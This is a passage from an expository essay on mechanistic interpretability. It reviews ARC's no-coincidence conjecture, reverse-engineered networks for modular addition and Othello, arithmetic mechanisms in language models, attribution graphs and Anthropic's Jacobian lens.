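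Let C be a reversible logic circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program V, which receives C and a string of advice, such that:

- for every C that has property P, some advice string makes V accept, and its length is at most a fixed power of the size of C;
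- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

Property P is surprising because C would almost never have it if it scrambled its inputs at random. When n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. With random scrambling, each of these would have about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such cases. The chance that there are none is about e^(−2ⁿ), or one in a number with some 455,000 digits. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has property P, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

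The advice need not be a proof. Suppose C leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the others with no visible pattern. The chance that C has property P is then about 37%. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, but may be unable to distinguish these from the ones that lack it. If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

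The conjecture conflicts with the idea that a network works by coincidence. Trained networks predict text far better than networks with random weights, and the Alignment Research Center expects there to be a structural reason for this. Wolfram's rule arrays are not good counterexamples, because a coincidence needs a structural explanation only if it is too unlikely to occur by chance among all the candidates. For n = 20, the number of circuits that the suggested random method can generate has fewer than 70,000 digits, so almost certainly none of them would have property P by chance. An array that lasts exactly 50 steps is much less remarkable. Each position can have either of two rules, which allows so many arrays that many of them may last exactly 50 steps by chance. For a language model, one would have to determine whether its abilities are too improbable to occur by chance even among all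 the possible settings of its weights.

Even if the conjecture is true, people may not be able to read the reasons. The Alignment Research Center thinks the advice could probably be roughly proportional in length to the circuit itself, which for a language model would mean billions of numbers. That is short only compared with checking every input. The group wants to use explanations in calculations, for example to estimate how often a model will fail badly, and does not require that people can understand them.

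The conjecture remains open. Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center reports that when the group used a reader's suggestion to generate small circuits with property P, the reason they had it was obvious from looking at them. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker version implies arbitrarily stronger ones. The group suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P by pure chance. *A Mike's-Eye View* still includes the general principle in the group's research programme, but describes many of its ideas about identifying structure as "half-baked" and says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be a "huge red flag". If the conjecture is false, the Alignment Research Center might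 stop believing that networks are explainable in its sense and look for a new research direction.

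## Evidence from small networks that have been reverse-engineered

Compact mechanisms are easiest to look for in a small network with a single task, because researchers can study every weight and can often test the network on every possible input.

### Adding by turning circles

The best-understood case is modular addition, in which sums wrap around to zero at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible problems. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 37 comes after 36.

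From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out this algorithm:

1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(w*a*) and sin(w*a*), and *b* into cos(w*b*) and sin(w*b*), for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113. In the main network, k was 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each frequency arranges the numbers around a circle. For k = 14, adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113 of a turn.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these values using the angle-addition identities:

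cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. For each candidate answer c from 0 to 112, the final weights compute

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

and add up the results for the five frequencies. The total is the logit for c. Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c, this step is only a weighted sum.

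The score peaks at the right answer because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. The angle is k(a + b − c)/113 turns. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, this is a whole number only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113. The right answer is the only c from 0 to 112 that meets this condition. For 100 + 50 and c = 37, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is k turns and all five cosines equal 1.

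One frequency would be enough in principle, but the best wrong answers would score 0.998 against the right answer's 1, so a little noise could cause an error. The wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one differ between frequencies, so with five equally weighted frequencies, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. They replaced 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with formulas that each use the sines and cosines of one frequency, and the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) rose by only 3%. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The algorithm uses ten directions in the MLP's activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, while keeping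 only the rest raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Unlike the helix in GPT-J, which left out something that the model uses, this explanation seems to leave out mostly noise.

### What happens before the jump

The network did not start out with this algorithm. It soon got every training problem right but did badly on new ones until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. This delayed jump is called grokking. To find out what had changed in the network, Nanda and colleagues tracked two quantities. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its logits. The excluded loss is its loss on the training problems when those frequencies are removed.

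Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training problems and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the restricted loss began to fall and the excluded loss rose, so the network was increasingly relying on the circles even for problems it had already memorised. Its loss on new problems hardly changed over this period, and it began to solve them only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as it shed its memorised answers. The cause seems to be weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training, because the circles need smaller weights than the memorised answers do.

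A mechanism that forms gradually can therefore produce a sudden change in behaviour. But Nanda and colleagues could define these two measures only after they knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

Later work has made part of the training process predictable. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied two-layer networks without attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, and one comes to dominate during training. This is the frequency that starts out strong and whose phase in the neuron's incoming weights best matches its phase in the outgoing weights. It grows exponentially faster than the others, so one can predict from the starting weights which frequency a neuron will adopt, without running the training. Havlík's argument from grokking would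 lead one to expect no such shortcut to a result of training. The main proofs are for neurons that square their input, whereas the experiments used a more common type.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that although a network can solve the problem with sines and cosines, training won't necessarily find that solution. It criticises an earlier analysis for assuming that sines and cosines are the right terms, and tries instead to derive them from statistics of the training data.

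The circles are also relevant to the argument that training favours simple arrangements. Neural collapse would place the 113 answers at equal distances from one another, which requires 112 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that networks trained on modular addition repeatedly learn a two-dimensional circle instead. The arrangement depends on the structure of the task, so a general bias towards simplicity would not be enough to predict it.

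### Clocks and pizzas

Even for this task, networks do not all seem to learn the same algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. They use the name "Clock" for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. When they fixed the attention to weight every token equally, the network could no longer use attention to multiply information about *a* by information about *b*, and it learned a different algorithm, which they call the "Pizza".

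The Pizza algorithm places *a* and *b* on a circle and takes the point halfway between them. Its horizontal position is

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

and its vertical position is the same with sin(w(a + b)/2) as the last factor. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, and the network has to find out which slice the midpoint is in. It can do this with absolute values, which are easier for an MLP to compute than products. The two algorithms give an answer c these scores:

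Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza unreliable when the two numbers lie almost opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums differ. The network with fixed attention had this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues restricted it to one circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. The network solved 32.8% of the problems with that one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

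Many networks used neither arrangement, and the kinds that people understand best were a minority in these experiments. Of the transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34% of those with one layer placed the numbers in clean circles, as did between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The test for a clean circle was strict, but some of the networks that failed it arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues left these for later study.

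In two papers from 2025, overlapping teams argue that these solutions differ less than they seem to. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) relates them all to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. A prime such as 59 cannot be split up in this way. Instead, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the network picks the number that the sets have in common.

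McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six randomly chosen frequencies are enough at modulus 113 to give the right answer, with 90% probability, a lead of at least a tenth of the maximum score, and nine are enough at modulus 11,300. They counted the frequencies in trained networks of several designs and found the same slow growth.

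Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, deny that the Clock occurs naturally in trained networks. They grouped the neurons that share a frequency and examined the inputs these neurons receive. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as the Pizza predicts. This was true even of a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. They also compared 703 trained networks of each design and found almost no difference between those with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention. The networks they studied only do modular addition, so the finding does not settle what GPT-J does. All sides agree that these networks use circles and a handful of frequencies, but it took more than two years to find out that the accepted account of a one-layer network might be wrong.

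### Othello-GPT and its board

In modular addition, both the representation and the mechanism are compact. Othello-GPT is a more interesting test because the two seem to come apart.

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's input was only lists of squares, without the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network. On the kind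 of games they had removed, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, but using small neural networks as probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%. They then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and checked whether the network now predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Its predictions differed from the legal ones by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

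Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they classified discs as black or white, whereas the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. This makes sense because the same network predicts moves for both sides. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were over 99% accurate in the later layers. Adding one of these directions to the activations changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier, more complicated method, with an average of 0.10 errors. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), such a probe works even on a version with a single layer. The representation had looked complicated only because researchers had described it in the wrong terms, and the same may be true of other networks in which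 people have found nothing simple.

The interventions are good evidence that Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board. However, from about the middle of the game, the network often works out all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler clues are enough to identify legal moves once few squares are empty. Changing the board representation late in the game still changes the moves the network predicts, so it probably uses both the board and some quicker methods.

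### Many rules, one board

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 research report, concludes that the network probably has no single general method for working out the board, and instead uses a "bag of heuristics", many narrow rules whose combined outputs give the right answer. One such rule is that if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This is wrong if B4 or C4 was already that player's, and later layers then have to correct it. The network's estimate for a square often goes up and down from layer to layer, as expected if many unreliable rules contribute to it. The report does not rule out that the network also uses a short algorithm.

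The evidence is stronger for the step from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, each a line of opposing discs with one of the player's own at the end. Individual neurons in three of the layers detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron. In layer 5, the trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. When the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves well, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

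Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. Outside the middle of the board, the probability of the move fell almost to zero in 7.7% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 0.8% of those where a different pattern did. The neurons do what the rules describe, but in most positions the network could still partly predict the move without them, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues cite work by Maar on circuits that pass changes of ownership from move to move and do not consist of rules.

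A compact representation can therefore rest on a much less compact mechanism. The board is a list of 64 squares with three possible values each, and anyone who knows it can work out the legal moves. Describing how Othello-GPT computes the board and uses it would take many pages. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the network as a compelling example of a model that tracks a changing situation. That can be true even if the network uses a large number of narrow rules to do it.

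The network's architecture makes its computation likely to be somewhat untidy. A person would follow the game one move at a time, which takes up to 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also cannot start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is available only in late layers, which earlier layers cannot access. It therefore has to do much of the work in parallel, using partial results.

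It is harder to say whether the rules themselves have a short description. A reader of the 2024 report pointed out that an ordinary program for checking moves, with a few loops, also makes the processor carry out a long series of local checks. If a machine performed all the checks at once, they would look like many unrelated rules, although a short program generates them. A short rule also generates the 1,036 patterns: choose any square, any of the eight directions and an end square at least two steps away in that direction, which gives exactly 1,036 possibilities. This rule describes what the neurons achieve together. But some neurons cover several patterns, and some patterns have no neuron that detects them well, so an account of which neuron does what would still be long.

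### A shape predicted in advance

The researchers who studied addition and Othello found the representations by examining trained networks. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) instead calculated the shape a representation should have and then looked for it. They trained small transformers on symbols produced by a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits symbols that depend on the state. An observer who sees only the symbols can predict them best by keeping a probability for each hidden state and updating these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each symbol.

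Suppose a machine has three states, each with its own symbol, A, B or C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 90% or moves to either of the other two with probability 5% each. It then emits the symbol of its current state with probability 85% and each of the other two symbols with probability 7.5%. An observer who starts with no information and sees an A should assign the three states probabilities of 85%, 7.5% and 7.5%. A second A would change these to about 97%, 1% and 1%, whereas a B would change them to about 36%, 59% and 5%. Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences from a machine of this kind can form an intricate fractal pattern.

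Shai and colleagues found that a linear map from the residual stream to the triangle reproduced the predicted fractal. The match is impressive because nobody would choose such a shape after the fact to fit the data. But in a machine like the one above, the probabilities of the next symbol already determine the observer's beliefs, so any good predictor must contain those beliefs in some form. They therefore also tested a process in which different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The activations also differed between these beliefs, although the information was spread over several layers. However, a linear map is a kind of probe, and it does not by itself show how the network uses the beliefs.

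Bayes' rule processes the symbols one at a time, which raises the same difficulty as following a game of Othello. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that the attention layer of a one-layer transformer makes a parallel approximation instead, which later layers refine in deeper networks. When they added this constraint to the theory, it predicted both the distorted shapes they saw and the attention pattern. A parallel workaround therefore sometimes has a short mathematical description, rather than being a bag of heuristics.

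### Were these cases too easy?

Training can produce mechanisms that people can find, write down and test by intervention. Anyone who claims that trained networks nearly always lack such mechanisms has to explain why the small networks that have been reverse-engineered are exceptions.

One explanation is that researchers chose the tasks because they are simple. Mathematicians understood modular addition long before anyone trained a network to do it, and the rules of Othello are short. Sun and Toneva (2026) note in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that interpreting a model that solves a complex task is at least as hard as designing an algorithm for that task by hand. Nobody has written down an algorithm for continuing an arbitrary text, so researchers cannot guess a language model's algorithm and check it, as they could with modular addition. Even the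 modular addition network took Nanda and colleagues a lot of manual work to reverse-engineer.

This objection is strong, but it applies to some findings more than others. Researchers did not have the Pizza algorithm in mind when they began, and they had to give up their own description of the Othello board before they could see how the network represented it. Familiarity with a task helps people recognise a mechanism, but it did not let these researchers predict which one they would find.

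Small networks may also be harder to explain than large ones in some ways. Simon and colleagues expect their future theory of deep learning to fail in many small or handcrafted cases, which would mean that some regularities become clear only in larger networks. The 2024 report on Othello-GPT suggests that the network's 25 million weights may be far more than the game requires, leaving plenty of room to memorise rules. A network with fewer spare weights might have to learn something more general.

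Evidence from a network that wasn't trained to be studied would answer the objection better. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, then the strongest neural chess engine. They found that it represents the best moves for later turns, and that in certain positions its choice of move depends heavily on these representations. Looking ahead is a recognisable part of a chess algorithm, and here it appeared in a network built to win games. The evidence covers only some positions, so it doesn't establish how much of Leela's play comes from looking ahead and how much comes from rules like those in Othello-GPT.

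## Evidence from large language models

The networks in the previous section each learned one task. A language model learns thousands of tasks from general text and uses the same weights for all of them, so there is less reason to expect a simple mechanism for any one task. Three groups have looked for the mechanism behind arithmetic and described it differently.

### Three accounts of arithmetic

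Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether models do arithmetic with a general algorithm or from memory. They studied four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. They applied activation patching to one component at a time and found that a few attention heads and most of the MLPs had large effects. When they replaced the activations of all other components with averages, the model kept 96% of its performance.

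In the second half of the model, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, were enough. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem, and many of the plots showed a simple pattern. One neuron was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and its outgoing weights raised the logits of the answers in that range. Others responded to a property of one number, such as whether it was even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one pattern of this kind.

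No single rule gives the answer. If a second neuron favours results that end in 8, then both neurons favour 158, 168 and 178, and other rules have to settle on 158. This is a bag of heuristics, like the one proposed for Othello-GPT. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems less. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a problem brought accuracy close to zero. Slightly more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they raised the logit of the right answer less. The researchers had suspected that errors occur when too few rules apply.

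Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix in GPT-J, one of the four models. They too found that few neurons matter, as 1% of them were enough for the model to solve 80% of the problems. But they described the input to each neuron with a formula of linear terms and cosines of *a*, *b* and *a* + *b*, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced the neurons' real inputs with the values from these formulas, the model kept about three quarters of its performance.

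The same neuron can fit both descriptions. Suppose its input is cos(2π(*a* + *b* − 8)/10), which equals 1 when the sum ends in 8, 0.81 when it ends in 7 or 9, and less for other digits. If the neuron responds only to inputs above 0.9, it matches the heuristic "the sum ends in 8", and on the helix account it reads the component with period 10. With a period of 100, the same threshold selects a range of about 15 neighbouring sums, which looks like a heuristic about the sum's size.

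They disagree about how the model computes the answer. Nikankin and colleagues think that periodic features are only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J builds the helix for *a* + *b* with the angle-addition identities, as in modular addition, but could not isolate that step. If many narrow rules build the helix, then GPT-J has a compact representation without a compact mechanism, much as Othello-GPT does with its board. The helix also fits subtraction of 23, where it recovers 7.05 of a possible 7.45, better than it fits division by 5 or multiplication by 1.5. A model could use something like the Clock for addition and subtraction and heuristics for other operations.

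*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths for 36 + 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. In the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be wrong by up to four in either direction without changing the answer. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no explicit sum, such as one where the model had to work out the year in which a journal volume appeared, so a narrow rule can be part of a widely useful mechanism.

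All three accounts separate a number's rough size from its last digit. In GPT-J these are the line and the dials, in the bag of heuristics they are rules about ranges and remainders, and in Claude they are two paths. The accounts are therefore largely compatible and differ mainly in their level of description, but they leave open how the models compute the last digit. A table of last digits needs 55 entries, one for each pair of digits if order does not matter, whereas adding angles handles every pair with one operation. GPT-J and Claude may really differ here, but the researchers also used different tools, and the tool used on Claude tends to produce descriptions that look like tables.

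### How an attribution graph is built

That tool produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that were active while a model chose one token and of how strongly each affected the others. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method, which has five steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLPs. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The training rewards accurate imitation with few active features, because such features are usually easier to interpret than neurons.
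2. Run the original model on a prompt and record its attention patterns, along with the factors by which it rescales its activations.
3. Build a replacement model for this prompt, with transcoder features instead of neurons and the recorded patterns and factors as fixed numbers. At every layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's imitation.
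4. Calculate how much each input token, feature and error term adds to every later feature and to the logits of the likeliest next tokens.
5. Remove the weak connections, group features with similar meanings, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

The fixed numbers make the fourth step simple, because the route from one feature to the next then involves only sums and multiplication by constants. If feature i has activation aᵢ, and wᵢⱼ is the constant for the route from i to j, then

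input to feature j = Σᵢ aᵢwᵢⱼ + contributions from input tokens and error terms

and aᵢwᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from i to j.

The error terms make the replacement model's output exactly match the original's on that prompt. This match isn't evidence that the graph is right, because error terms would produce it even with a useless transcoder. They resemble the list of flipped dots in Dennett's picture, and it matters how much of the output depends on them. When Ameisen and colleagues left them out, the replacement model with their largest transcoder gave the same most likely token as the original model on only 50% of prompts. Researchers also can't trace an error term back to its causes, so a path traced back through the graph stops when it reaches one.

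The graph also leaves out why the model attended to one token instead of another, because the attention patterns are fixed. In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method for adding this. A more worrying problem is that the transcoder may compute the output differently from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a small logical model whose true computation was known and took several steps. The transcoder replaced these with a sum of one-step rules that gave the same behaviour. This was possible because its features can write directly to much later layers, and it was favoured because training rewarded using few features. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models. The table of last digits in Claude might be a result of this tendency, although nobody has shown that it is.

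Other groups have since built versions of the method for open models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list tools that cover small models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Researchers outside Anthropic can therefore check such claims on these models, but not on Claude.

### State capitals and rhymes

The graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". It also shows a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin alongside this two-step route. The swap of Texas for California took place in the original model, so its result does not depend on whether the transcoder is faithful. The result shows that the two-step route is strong enough to determine the answer.

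Rhymes are a harder test, because the model has to prepare for a word several tokens ahead. Anthropic's researchers had Claude continue a poem after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. This is good evidence of an intermediate representation, partly because the researchers had set out to show that Claude wrote word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

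These examples are successes, but the overall results are mixed. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph showed only part of what the model did, and they had to simplify it by hand. Their remark about an overwhelmingly large causal graph referred to simple prompts like these.

The other three quarters are consistent with irreducibility, but they do not establish it. A graph may be unsatisfying because the computation has no short description, but also because error terms account for too much of the computation or because the important step lies in the attention patterns. The method cannot distinguish these causes. The proportion also depends on which prompts the researchers chose, so it does not estimate how many of Claude's capabilities people can explain.

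### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line. In many texts, every line has the same maximum width. To continue such a text, a model has to work out the width, count the characters in the current line, and start a new line if the next word will not fit. It has to do this from tokens of varying length, without access to the individual characters.

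The study found that Claude represents the number of characters so far in a line as a position on a curve in activation space. The curve winds through about six dimensions, and similar counts lie close together on it. Claude represents the line's width on a similar curve.

The bends in the curve make it easier to compare the two numbers. Attention heads compare two lists of activations by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. If counts lay on a straight line through zero, the result would grow with both numbers, whether or not they were equal. On a circle, the result for count c and width k is

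cos(w(c − k))

where w sets how far apart neighbouring counts are. This is largest when c equals k. If the head first turns the counts forward by d characters, it is largest when c = k − d, meaning that d characters remain. Claude's curve is more complicated than a circle, but certain attention heads turn it in just this way. Different heads turn it by different amounts, and together they give a good estimate of the space left. Later parts of the model compare this with the length of the next word.

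One can also describe the curve as a family of features, each active over its own range of counts. The choice between these two descriptions is the same as the choice between a list of heuristics and a helix. Here the curve is the shorter description. It also accounts for the comparison, because turning a curve is a single operation, whereas a list of features would need a separate connection for each pair of matching ranges.

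### The Jacobian lens

In 2025 Anthropic estimated that people needed a few hours to understand the circuits in an attribution graph for a prompt of only tens of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a way to read activations that takes much less work. It translates the residual stream at any layer into a ranked list of words.

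A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here, each entry gives the amount by which one activation in the final layer would change if one activation in an earlier layer ℓ changed slightly. The lens uses an average of such tables:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final layer, token t′) / ∂h(layer ℓ, token t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, the tokens t in each, and t′, which is either t or any later token. To read an activation, one multiplies it by J_ℓ, then applies the model's usual conversion from the final layer to logits. The words with the highest logits are those the activation would tend to make the model output, immediately or later. An activation might promote a word for reasons specific to one context, and averaging removes most such effects. An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and treats every layer as if it were the last, which works poorly in early layers.

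When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 a few layers later, and finally 49.

Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to a direction in the residual stream. Researchers can exchange two of these directions by measuring how much of each an activation contains and swapping the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. After they swapped "soccer" for "rugby", the model said "rugby". This is not very surprising, since the lens is designed to find directions that influence what the model says.

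A better test uses a word that the model never outputs. Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model continued with 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the continuation to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swaps of the answer itself, so the model uses the middle step before it has the answer. This is evidence that the swaps don't work simply because the direction for "ant" contains some of the direction for "6".

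The lens also showed planned rhymes. Sonnet 4.5 followed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and "fight" was already near the top of the lens's list when that line began. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

A model can use the same direction to answer different kinds of question. When researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent in reply to three different prompts. A larger test used four kinds of question for each of four categories, which were countries, months, animals and number words. The model's top answer was the right one for the new word in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and badly for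 number words. The model may compute with small numbers in some other way, or its representation of them may not match a single direction per word, as would be the case with a helix like GPT-J's.

### How much of the processing the lens covers

Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings to global workspace theory, which holds that the human brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and mostly separately. According to the theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of these processes. The researchers propose that a language model has something similar, which they call the J-space. It is the set of activations that one can build by adding up a small number of the lens's directions. Press reports such as Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) adopted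 the name.

In the reported measurements, the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. About 25 directions are typically active at once. The directions carry meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers, and after that the list mostly shows the next token.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how much the J-space affects the model's answers. For each unspoken middle step, they estimated the full pattern of activations and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Although the J-space part made up only 10 to 15% of the pattern's variation, swapping it alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping only the remainder did so on 28%, and on just 6% when the researchers kept the remainder from affecting the J-space. For this kind of question, then, the answer depends mostly on a small,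 readable part of the activations.

Other tasks barely depend on the intermediate representation. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that representation. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

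Line length gave a similar result. While the model was continuing a text, no character counts appeared in the lens, and replacing every count in the forties with one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, counts did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The lens alone would therefore not have revealed the curve that the model uses to place line breaks.

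In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at every token, apart from those for words the model was about to say. The model still classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that flexible reasoning needs the J-space and automatic processing does not. They add that defining automatic tasks as those that do not need the J-space would make this conclusion true by definition. They also have no way to predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

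In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare the J-space with the version of the theory that they helped develop. They see several close similarities but also limits to the parallel, and they suggest further tests. The swaps and removals are evidence about the model whether or not the comparison with the brain holds, so the comparison matters little to whether AI capabilities can be explained.

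The lens has other limits. It can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Some lists make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or content that people fail to recognise. The last would be the nearest thing yet to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's alien concepts.

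Noise is at least part of the reason. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, point out that the original average weights every token equally, even though some add mostly noise. Their improved version sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and largely discards the clusters that give poor lists. This version finds the middle steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original does.

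### From one token to long reasoning

An attribution graph explains the choice of a single token, so explaining all 130 billion output tokens of the proof about fluid flow would require 130 billion graphs. The Jacobian lens needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer, so researchers can run it over a long transcript to look for passages to examine.

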